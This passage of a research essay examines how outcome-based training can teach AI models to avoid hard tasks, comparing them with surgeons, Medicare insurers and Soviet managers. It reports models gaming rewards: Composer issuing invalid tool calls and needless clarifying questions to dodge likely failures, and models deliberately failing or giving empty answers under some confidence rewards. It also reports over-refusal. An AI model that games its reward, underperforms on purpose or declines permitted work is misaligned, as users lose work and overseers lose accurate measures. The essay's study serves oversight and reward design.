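| 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |

*TIAR* (2026) derives the 50% threshold for the third rule and estimates the chance of success as the share of the group's non-abstaining attempts that were correct. The same logic applies partway through an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy stops as soon as the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for opting out.

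They also used a small probe to estimate the chance of success from a model's activations as it wrote, and stopped any answer whose estimate fell too low. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad-level problems. When 90% of its answers were stopped, 64% of the remaining ones were correct, compared with 34% under simpler stopping rules. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best simpler rule. The results show that the activations contain information about the chance of success, but not that either model would use it to opt out, because the researchers' probe made the decision.

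A fixed opt-out score can produce residual selection even if nobody uses a risk model in training. In the earlier group of tasks rated at 60%, the agent solves half the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. An agent trained with an opt-out score of d = 0.5 will learn to decline the half it solves less often. If a customer then uses the risk model to evaluate the agent and leaves out the declined tasks, the agent scores +20 for work of ordinary quality.

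d should equal the value of an opt-out to the user. It is 0.5 if declined tasks go to a human who succeeds half the time at no extra cost, and 0 if declined tasks are left undone and a failed attempt does no damage.

### Why trained models may miss the threshold

The formula assumes that a model maximises its expected score exactly, but actual training can give quite different results. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied from −1 to 0 across five separate training runs. By the formula, the threshold rises from 0% to 50% as this reward increases, so models should decline more and more questions. With a reward of −1, they answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where only questions with less than a 5% chance of success are worth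 declining, the share answered dropped abruptly. Further increases in the reward made little difference.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives one explanation for such jumps. If answering loses points on average, training makes the model less willing to answer in general, including on questions it would probably get right. Once the model hardly ever answers, it gets very few rewards that could reverse the trend. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but here that penalty's effect fades at the same rate as the reward signal. In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model began to recover, but only late in training.

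They also found that a common version of same-task comparison, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's results, can change the threshold without the developer noticing. Suppose the model abstains in all but one of eight attempts and abstaining earns zero. After the division, the one answer gets a reward of √7 ≈ 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but when answers are this rare, training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

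A model that declines every task, or declines tasks at random, is not cream-skimming. The tasks it keeps are no easier than the ones it declines, so its adjusted score stays the same while its users get less work done. These experiments are better evidence that training can make a model decline too often than that it teaches the model to decline the tasks that would lower its score.

### Training on real use

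Same-task comparison requires tasks that can be repeated. Mathematics problems and simulated programming projects are easy to repeat, but a real user's request usually arises only once. The overseer could copy the files and run the model again, but the user will not react to eight versions of the same edit. The baseline then has to come from other requests, which raises the problem that some requests are harder than they look.

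Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (discussed in AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge*, March 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) from people's use of the current model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of a simulation to get right, and training on real use removes the need to simulate one.

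They report two ways in which Composer learned to opt out. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second example, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Nothing in the reward pushed it back toward editing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

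This is the most direct evidence that training on real use can teach a model to avoid likely failures, but it comes from a company's brief account, which gives no figures for how much likelier the avoided tasks were to fail. Jackson and colleagues don't mention adjusting rewards for difficulty, so Composer may have avoided tasks that any risk model would have marked as hard. Trial and error would produce the same behavior, as in the example of the refund questions, though they write as if Composer did this on purpose.

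Jackson and colleagues believe such behaviour is harder to sustain in real use, because users who want their work done will object, whereas a simulation only records a higher score. Users will certainly notice a broken tool call, but they may find it harder to tell a question Composer needed to ask from one that only postponed a risky edit.

Some measures of user satisfaction can also hide selection. In a trial of Composer 1.5, Cursor's method increased the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. If persistence is measured as a rate per edit, a model could raise it by making better edits or by making only safe ones.

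Delayed feedback makes cream-skimming harder to correct. Users currently respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work in the background for hours at a time, which would give Cursor fewer but clearer responses, because users would be judging a complete piece of work. With fewer responses, the overseer would also take longer to discover which tasks the model has learned to avoid.

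### Experiments in which models choose their tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models decline tasks they are likely to fail when failure costs money. Each model played a software contractor and was offered nine jobs in turn, each to write a short Python program. It could decline at no cost, or accept and gain $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. It estimated its chance of success before each decision and learned the result after each attempt.

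The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small changes for two models released later. Half the tasks on offer were solvable. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even on average, as would one that declined everything. In general,

average profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

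A perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per offer. One that accepted 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others would make 20 cents per offer. It would succeed at 70% of the tasks it accepted, compared with 50% of all tasks offered.

The models nearly always followed a threshold, accepting a task if they estimated a high enough chance of success. Their thresholds were above 50%, which partly made up for their overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable with experience. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly, and most of the extra profit came from declining more tasks. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the tasks, as a perfect forecaster would. GPT-4.1 had similar failures but hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

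The experiment shows that some models can use their own forecasts to improve their results by declining work. It doesn't show that outcome-based training teaches them to do so, since nobody trained the models on the profits. Their instructions were to maximise profit and to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Declining was also legitimate, because a failed attempt cost money.

The researchers' choice of tasks also limits the result. Every model succeeded on the solvable tasks and failed on the rest, so an overseer with other models' results could have predicted the outcome of every contract. The models had information that a crude risk model would omit, but the experiment could not show whether they had information about their own particular strengths.

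Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two tasks and then work on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

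Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium. It might also be an aversion to failure, because the three tedious tasks had right answers and the three creative ones did not. Converting 40 temperatures gives a model more chances to make an error than converting 20, but writing more metaphors doesn't add chances for that kind of error. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't measure the models' chances of success.

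In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the study's ratings, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one at the reference level. If users reward pleasant answers, these questions are hard to score well on, even when they are easy to answer correctly. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether models avoid them for that reason, and they argue that training does not readily explain many of the preferences they found.

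The direct evidence is limited because none of these studies trained a model on outcomes, let it decline tasks, and then checked whether the tasks it kept were easier than a risk model predicted.

### Models that attempt too much

Much outcome-based training instead encourages models to attempt hard cases. If failing and opting out both earn zero, a model should try anything it has any chance of getting right. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, makes this point about exams that don't penalize wrong answers. It considers the incentive to guess clearest as a problem for factual questions.

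Artificial Analysis's own exam has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It gives points for correct answers, deducts them for wrong ones and gives zero for a refusal. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The rate roughly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

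Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November 2026 at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it can't answer correctly is hardly avoiding difficult cases, though some of its guesses may have been reasonable. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model should answer when it is 60% sure, and it will then be wrong 40% of the time.

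The same figures show how much opting out can affect a comparison between models. The exam's overall score is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This formula matches the published scores for the two Gemini models to within a point, and applying it to Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 gives the last row of this table.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among questions answered |
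|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Opus gets the most questions right, but it would rank last if an evaluator scored each model only on the questions it chose to answer. Argon's refusals are mostly legitimate, since a user is better off with no answer than with a wrong one. They would amount to cream-skimming if the evaluator left them out of the score and mistook the resulting 96% for a measure of how much Argon knows.

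Developers seem able to change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, had a rate of 88% on a previous version of the exam. A model that attempts too much could therefore be followed by a version that attempts too little, particularly if developers reduce guessing by rewarding refusals more.

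### AI models compared with surgeons and insurers

There are three main reasons to expect more cream-skimming from AI models than from people. One is that training directly changes the system that chooses which tasks to attempt. In the American job training programme, the centre earned the reward, but its case workers chose the applicants. In a trained model, each reward changes the parameters that determine whether the model attempts the next task.

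Training also draws on far more cases than a surgeon does. Under free selection, a signal that explains an extra 1% of the variance in results gains an agent about 4 percentage points. With success rates near 60%, a gain of that size reaches two standard errors after about 600 cases. A surgeon who performs 150 operations a year would need four years to detect it. A widely used model completes many more than 600 tasks in one of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so training can pick up advantages too small for a surgeon to notice.

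The third reason is that an overseer can't assume a model has anything like the professional ethics that may restrain surgeons and case workers. Developers try to train models to be helpful and honest, and this may restrain cream-skimming. But outcome-based training keeps adjusting the same parameters that store this restraint, whereas a surgeon's conscience doesn't come from the report card. If opting out increases the model's reward, further training may gradually remove the restraint.

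However, an overseer has far more control over an AI model than a health department has over a surgeon. It can assign tasks without letting the model decline them, rerun a task as often as it likes, and check a refusal by giving the task to another copy. When Cursor discovered that its Composer model was avoiding hard tasks, it could change the reward and release a corrected model within hours.

Rewards based on things other than results can also teach a model to opt out. Composer's habit of asking questions arose from a reward that depended partly on its edits, before anyone knew whether the finished program would work. A reward for good intermediate steps could do the same if it scored a polite question or a tidy handover above a risky attempt.

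AI models are therefore more prone to cream-skimming only in some settings. When an overseer assigns repeatable tasks and counts every opt-out as a failure, a model has less opportunity to cream-skim than a surgeon with a waiting list. A model trained on one-off requests, with opt-outs left out of the score, has plenty of opportunity and learns from far more cases than any surgeon. Long projects for real users are closer to the second setting, and the knowledge gap is also most likely to grow there.

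## Using the agent's own difficulty estimate in its reward

On a one-off project for a real user, the overseer may have no past results to go on, and the best judge of the task's difficulty may be the agent about to attempt it. The overseer could therefore ask the agent to state its chance of success, r, before it starts, and score the result against r instead of the risk model's prediction. Agents that reported honestly would average zero on every case, so their private knowledge would gain them nothing. But the agent would have a reason to choose r for its effect on the reward.

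### A baseline that the agent chooses

The reward under this proposal is y − r. If the agent's true chance of success is p, it expects a reward of p − r, which is highest when r is zero. A surgeon scored this way would report that every patient is certain to die. The reward is then just the raw outcome y, so the agent prefers easy cases as much as it did without risk adjustment.

The overseer can make false reports costly by adding a penalty for inaccuracy, with a weight λ:

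reward = (y − r) − λ(y − r)².

Averaged over success and failure, this comes to

(p − r) − λ[(p − r)² + p(1 − p)].

The agent still gains by understating its chances, but the penalty grows with the square of the understatement, so it stops at

r = p − 1/(2λ).

With λ = 2, the agent understates every chance by 25 percentage points. An overseer who knows this can add the 25 points back and recover p, except for cases below 25%, where the agent can only report zero. If λ is 0.5 or less, the agent reports zero for every case.

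The scheme therefore reveals a good deal of what the agent knows. What it does to the agent's preferences is another matter. Putting the best report back into the formula gives an expected reward of

1/(4λ) − λp(1 − p).

For λ = 2, this works out as follows:

| True chance of success | Best report | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | +0.105 | −1.495 | −0.055 |
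| 50% | 25% | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 30% | 5% | −0.855 | −0.055 | −0.295 |

The agent now prefers predictable cases, so it would rather take a case it will probably fail than one with a 50% chance of success. Once it has reported a 5% chance of success, it loses 0.8 points by succeeding. An agent that can fail on purpose can report a zero chance, submit nothing and earn exactly zero, which beats an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 93%.

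Changing λ does not help. The chance of success raises the reward through y and lowers it by the same amount through r, leaving only the penalty for unpredictability. A larger λ brings the reports closer to the truth but makes uncertain cases even less attractive.

### The limit on any self-report

No cleverer formula solves the problem as long as the overseer sees one result per case and has no outside information about it. Whatever the agent reports, the report fixes two numbers: A(r), which the agent earns if it succeeds, and B(r), which it earns if it fails. Its expected reward is

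p·A(r) + (1 − p)·B(r).

For any given report, this is a straight line in p with slope A(r) − B(r). The agent picks whichever report gives the highest line at its own p. Its best expected reward, V(p), therefore follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and an edge of that kind can bend upwards but never downwards. In mathematical terms, V is convex. Its slope at any p is the slope of the line that the agent has picked:

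V′(p) = A(r) − B(r).

The left side measures how much more the agent expects to earn from a slightly easier case, which is its incentive to select. The right side is how much more it earns for success than for failure. To end selection, the overseer has to make V flat, and the agent then earns as much by failing as by succeeding.

Self-reports do not offer a better compromise either. Suppose the overseer wants a success to be worth at least k points more than a failure on every case. V must then rise by at least k for each unit of p, so an agent gains at least 0.4k when it swaps a case with a 40% chance of success for one with an 80% chance. The overseer could hold the gain to exactly 0.4k by ignoring the reports and giving k points for each success.

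The shape of V also affects effort. Because its slope cannot fall as p rises, a success is never worth more on a hard case than on an easy one. If reports change how much success is worth at all, they make it worth more on the cases where the agent already expects to do well. An agent with limited time then has a reason to set aside the hard cases.

The limit applies to cases with the same recorded features, since a risk model can still remove the advantage of cases whose recorded features make them look easier. It also assumes that the same agent chooses what difficulty to report and does the work, with a single reward for both. This need not be true of an AI model.

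### Bonuses for Soviet managers

Soviet planners faced a version of this problem. They set each factory a production target and paid its managers a bonus for beating it, so managers gained by understating what the factory could produce. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a reform, begun in 1971, that let managers choose their own targets.

The planners first propose a tentative target and bonus. The manager may then raise the target, which adds β to the planned bonus for each extra unit, or lower it, which subtracts β for each unit. At the end of the period, each unit produced above the manager's target adds α to the bonus, and each unit below it subtracts γ. An honest target earns the manager the largest bonus if 0 < α < β < γ. The official standards set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

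Suppose α is 0.7, β is 1 and γ is 1.3. The tentative target is 100 units, and the manager knows the factory can make 120.

| Manager's target | Change in planned bonus | Adjustment for actual output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +14 | +14 |
| 120 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| 140 | +40 | −26 | +14 |

A manager who is unsure how much the factory will produce does best by choosing a target with a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of being met, which is 50% with these numbers. Managers who dislike risk will choose a lower target.

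The scheme gets honest answers because it rewards managers for setting higher targets, whereas a reward of y − r falls as the target rises. It does not remove the advantage of an easy assignment. A manager who can predict output exactly earns β for every unit the factory can make, so the manager of a modern plant earns more than an equally good manager whose machines are worn out. This was not a serious defect for the planners, who needed to know in advance what each factory would produce because factories depended on one another for supplies.

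The scheme reveals less when each case can only succeed or fail. With the same coefficients, an agent does best by promising success whenever the chance of success is above 50% and failure whenever it is below, so the overseer learns only which side of 50% each case is on.

Weitzman also notes that planners tend to base future targets on recent output, so a manager who produces a lot this year can expect higher targets later. The reform reduced this problem by fixing targets and coefficients for five years at a time, but that only postponed the increase. An evaluator who builds agents' honest reports into the next risk model gives them a similar reason to hold back. Weitzman thought the scheme clever but had only sporadic reports of how it worked in practice.

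### Paying insurers by the severity they report

Medicare has long paid some agents more when they report more difficulty. Private plans submit their members' diagnoses, and many of these diagnoses raise what Medicare pays the plan. In an example from MedPAC, a plan would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease.

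A diagnosis, unlike a stated probability, can be checked against the patient's medical record, so plans cannot report whatever they like. Even so, MedPAC projects that plan members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut all the plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and Medicare has never cut them by more. That leaves the 4% excess mentioned earlier, at a cost of $22 billion.

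Some of the excess comes from honest reporting. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to record every diagnosis. Medicare estimates its payment formula from these incomplete records, so a plan that records every real illness will receive too much. An overseer could make the same mistake with an AI model by fitting a risk model to casual descriptions of tasks and then applying it to a thorough list of what might go wrong.

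The excess also varies between insurers. In the example with λ = 2, nearly every report was too low by the same 25 points, so the error was easy to correct. But MedPAC found that in 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the 5.9% cut, while eight organisations' coding exceeded traditional Medicare's level by more than 20%. A uniform cut underpays the first group and still overpays the second by a wide margin.

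Medicare has had more success by changing which diagnoses count. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a formula that gives less weight to conditions that private plans record unusually often, and MedPAC estimates that this lowered the excess by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. In a separate analysis, MedPAC (2026) found that the new formula had the largest effect, about 23 points, at the organisations that had coded most heavily under the old formula.

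*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a lower estimate of the remaining excess by staff of the agency that runs Medicare. They calculated that if the new formula had applied in 2022, the excess after the 5.9% cut would have been 1.5% to 2.0%, compared with 10% under the formula then in use. KFF considers this consistent with MedPAC's 4%, because plans' coding tends to grow over time and the two figures are four years apart. *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office also estimates about 4%. The 1.5% to 2.0% figure is best read as the formula's effect before insurers could adapt to it.

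Insurers may well adapt to limits on which diagnoses count. From 2027, Medicare will ignore diagnoses that insurers add after reviewing a patient's chart unless the insurers link those diagnoses to a visit. KFF points out that insurers could respond by linking more of them. Leaving out whatever agents can exaggerate can also allow residual selection, because a diagnosis that plans record too freely may still carry some information about who is ill, and plans can use that information once the formula ignores it.

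### Matching payments to costs weakens the incentive to save

Medicare could end selection by paying each plan exactly what its members cost, but the plan would then have no reason to control costs. *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems* (Geruso and McGuire, 2014) measures this trade-off using "fit" and "power". Fit is the share of the variation in members' costs that the payments match. Power is the share of an extra dollar of care that the plan itself pays.

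The simplest case is a payment that mixes the average cost of all members, with weight w, and the member's own actual cost, with weight 1 − w. The payment then misses the member's cost by w times that cost's distance from the average, which gives

fit = 1 − w² and power = w.

| Weight on the average, w | Fit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

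With w at 0.5, a plan earns $500 by enrolling someone who costs $1,000 less than average, and also earns $500 by saving $1,000 on a member's care. The two incentives fall together, as in the derivation for self-reports. As with the knowledge gap, matching three-quarters of the variation in costs only halves the gain from selecting members.

Economists had generally assumed that risk adjustment escapes this trade-off, because it pays for a patient's condition and not for the care provided. Geruso and McGuire object that a diagnosis is usually recorded during a doctor's visit or hospital stay, so the care that costs the plan money also produces the diagnosis that raises its payment.

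They measured the effect for the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, where payments depend on diagnoses from the same year. They randomly deleted medical events from two years of insurance claims and recalculated both costs and payments. Diagnosis-based adjustment had a fit of 0.40, more than twice that of adjustment based on the previous year's diagnoses. But its average power for hospital care was only about 0.62, and power ranged from 0.20 to 0.91 across the ten largest diagnostic categories. Plans would recover 80 cents of an extra dollar spent in the lowest-power category and 9 cents in the highest, which gives them a reason to favour some kinds of care. A plain mix with a fit of 0.40 would have a power of about 0.77 for every kind of care.

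Geruso and McGuire found that reinsurance, which repays insurers part of the cost of very expensive members, did better than the marketplaces' risk adjustment on fit, power and evenness across services. Their simulation measures insurers' incentives, not how insurers respond to them.

A difficulty signal for AI models could have the same defect. If an overseer judged a task's difficulty by how many steps the model took, every unnecessary step would make the task look harder and success more impressive.

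### Training AI models to report their confidence

Developers have begun to train AI models on the accuracy of their own estimates, though for a different purpose. Outcome-based training rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so models learn to sound sure of everything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and then a confidence, q, and rewarded it with

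y − (y − q)².

The penalty is the forecast's squared error (the Brier score). The reward has no separate penalty for a high q, so the best report is q = p. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often justified. They compared this model with one trained only for correctness.

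| Trained on | Correct answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The middle column compares the two among answers given with similar confidence. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, this gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and the area under the curve rose from 0.50 to 0.68. In repeats of the main experiment with two other models, the area rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 in one and from 0.53 to 0.58 in the other. Much of the improvement in those models came from lowering confidence overall. An overseer who wants to measure private knowledge needs estimates that rank tasks correctly, and the gains in ranking were modest.

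This reward encourages the model to report its difficulty estimate honestly, but it still favors selecting easier cases. With honest reporting, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the chance of success, so a case with an 80% chance is worth 0.64 and one with a 40% chance is worth 0.16. The table compares this reward with the others, setting the planners' tentative target and bonus to zero.

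| Reward | Certain failure | 40% chance | 80% chance | Gain from swapping 40% for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Self-reported baseline with penalty (λ = 2) | 0 | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Soviet bonus (α = 0.7, β = 1, γ = 1.3) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Only the self-reported baseline reduces the gain from the swap, and it does this by making certain failure the best of the three cases. The steeper incentive did no harm in Damani and colleagues' experiments, because the model could not choose its questions and the training compared 32 answers to each one. If the model could decline tasks, the same reward would encourage cream-skimming slightly more than rewarding results alone would.

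### Models that fail on purpose

Damani and colleagues also worked out when a reward for confidence stops a model from trying. An honest forecaster who expects to fail is penalized more if the attempt succeeds than if it fails. The bonus for success must be at least as large as this extra penalty at every p, which is equivalent to requiring that V never decrease as p rises. With the Brier score, the extra penalty is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

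The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, puts no such ceiling on the extra penalty for success, which is ln((1 − p)/p) and grows without limit as p approaches zero. If success earns a bonus of 1, it still lowers the reward of an honest forecaster whose p is below about 27%. Deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 65%.

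To test this, the researchers built a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. Trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its confidence was perfectly accurate but its predictions were never right. On the two-paragraph questions, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score still answered 59.5% correctly, which shows that training does not always find the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

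Another of their experiments comes close to testing the self-reported baseline. They took the model that answered 63% of questions correctly and continued its training with the Brier penalty alone. An honest model's expected reward is then −p(1 − p), the same as under the self-reported baseline with λ = 1, apart from a constant. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

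The collapse did not happen, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%, when the researchers applied the penalty only to the part of the output where the model assessed its confidence, and not to the answer. A developer can train an AI model's forecasts on one reward and its work on another, which is not possible with a surgeon. The limit derived above does not cover this arrangement, because no single reward governs both. If the forecast is accurate and the developer uses it as the baseline for the work, the average reward on every task is zero, and a success still earns a full point more than a failure. Damani and colleagues did not try this, and it might not last, since the two rewards change the same parameters and could interfere with each other.

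### Reading the estimate from activations

An overseer might avoid misreporting by using a probe to estimate the chance of success from the model's activations, instead of asking the model for a report. The overseer can then use that estimate as the baseline. As with separately trained forecasts, the model does not choose the estimate to increase its reward.

Whether training spoils the signal should depend on when the overseer takes the reading. A reading taken before the model writes anything depends only on the task and the model's current parameters. Training strengthens the choices that lead to higher rewards, but no later choice can lower that reading, so there is no direct pressure on the activations. The activations would come under pressure if the developer let training adjust them through the probe, or trained several versions of the model and kept the one that scored best, which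 might be the one whose activations made every task look hopeless.

Probe readings taken partway through a task are more easily influenced by what the model writes. They are useful to the overseer because the model learns about its chances as it works, but by then its activations also reflect what it has written. If the model writes many doubts in its notes and then succeeds, it gets a low baseline and a high reward, and training will reinforce writing doubts. The probe would then in effect be measuring the model's own report of difficulty. Refitting the probe on recent results would correct a general bias towards pessimism, but it could not tell easy tasks from hard ones if the activations no longer showed the difference. Even training that does not use a probe can make its readings less accurate, as happened to some of the difficulty probes in the small mathematics model described earlier.

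A probe also has to be good enough to replace the model's own estimate. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activations of the model trained on correctness alone, taken after it had answered. The probe's area under the curve was 0.55 on the two-paragraph questions and 0.65 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for the stated confidence of the model trained to report it. They tried only the simplest kind of probe on a single layer, so a better one might close the gap. The baseline doesn't include whatever the probe misses, so the model can still use that information to select cases. Even a perfect probe wouldn't help compare models, because adjusting for its estimates would remove the penalty for each model's own weaknesses, as same-task comparison does.

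Probes may be more useful as a check on the agent's choices than as part of its reward. Among tasks that the risk model rates the same, the overseer can compare probe readings for those the agent accepted and those it declined. If the readings show consistently lower expected success on the declined tasks, that would suggest the agent is still selecting tasks based on difficulty the risk model misses. Training gives the agent no incentive to distort readings that do not affect its reward, though this protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining the agent until it passes the check.

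## Scoring methods that work without knowing what the agent knows

Evaluators use self-reports and probes to try to find out how hard the agent expects a case to be. They can also reduce how much the agent gains from that knowledge without learning it. They can stop the agent from choosing its cases, or let it choose and then check its results, correct them, or change how much they count.

### Assigning cases at random and counting all of them

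The evaluator can assign cases to agents at random and count each case in the assigned agent's score even if the agent declines it. Among random cases with the same recorded features, m (the agent's forecast minus the risk model's) averages zero, so no agent can expect an easier set than its rivals, though it may get one by chance. If the standard deviation of m, σ, is 20 points, the average m has a standard deviation of 2 points over 100 random cases and half a point over 1,600.

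Some hospitals come close to this. The emergency department in *Dedicated Vertical Physician Pilot in a Rotational Patient Assignment Emergency Department* assigns patients to doctors in rotation. Elsewhere doctors pick their next patient from those waiting, and *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* finds that they differ in whom they pick. An evaluator who relies on random assignment should check that it is random. *Quantifying Nurse and Physician Clinical Performance for Mechanically Ventilated Patients* does this by estimating each clinician's performance on one group of patients, then testing whether it is related to how ill a second group were when the clinician first took charge of them. If the best performers kept receiving the healthiest patients, their scores would be suspect.

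The evaluator must also decide how to count a declined case. Counting it as a failure removes the gain from declining, but also penalizes useful referrals. The table shows the surgeon's expected score, in points, for operating on each of the three patients described earlier and for referring that patient to an average colleague. The risk model gives each patient an 80% chance of survival.

| Patient | Operate | Refer, counted as a failure | Refer, counted by what happens to the patient |
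|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | −10 | −80 | −10 |
| Needs an operation this surgeon rarely does | −10 | −80 | 0 |
| Very frail, but needs this surgeon's speciality | −5 | −80 | −15 |

If referrals count as failures, the surgeon operates on all three patients, including the one the colleague would treat better. If the evaluator instead follows each patient and credits the first surgeon with the eventual result, the surgeon gains by referring that patient and loses by referring the one who needs the surgeon's own speciality. But this rule also gives the surgeon credit for the colleague's work. A surgeon with a brilliant colleague would refer everybody, so the evaluator has to deduct points for the colleague's time.

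Developers of AI models face the same choice. Counting refusals as failures stops cream-skimming but encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that the vast majority of popular tests score refusals this way. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. But any fixed reward for declining restores some of the incentive to avoid hard questions.

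According to UNOS, a contractor for the national transplant network, overseers for many years judged American transplant programmes solely by whether patients and transplanted organs survived for a year. A programme could protect its survival rate by declining risky organs. Since July 2023 the overseers have also compared the share of offers each programme accepts with the share expected for similar offers across the country. HRSA's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* explains that the measure counts only organs that were eventually transplanted, so a programme is not penalised for refusing an organ that no programme used.

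An acceptance target limits how many cases an agent declines, but not which ones. Suppose a programme's target is to accept half of a group of offers that look alike on paper. If it can tell which half is better, it can accept that half, meet its target and gain about 0.80σ, as much as if it could choose cases freely. Assigning cases at random and counting every one prevents this selection.

### Uneven effort under random assignment

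An agent that cannot choose its cases can still "park" the hard ones, giving them little effort. Even with risk adjustment, the expected result for a case is fixed once the case is on the agent's list, so the agent still gains most by working where an hour of effort most raises the chance of success.

The Work Programme, a British scheme for the long-term unemployed, began in 2011. The government divided the country into 18 areas, each with two or three main contractors, and assigned clients at random among the contractors in their area (Carter and Whitworth 2015, *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*). Contractors earned most of their money when a client found a job and kept it. The government sorted clients into nine groups, mainly by the type of benefit they claimed, and paid different amounts for each group to discourage contractors from neglecting the hardest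 cases.

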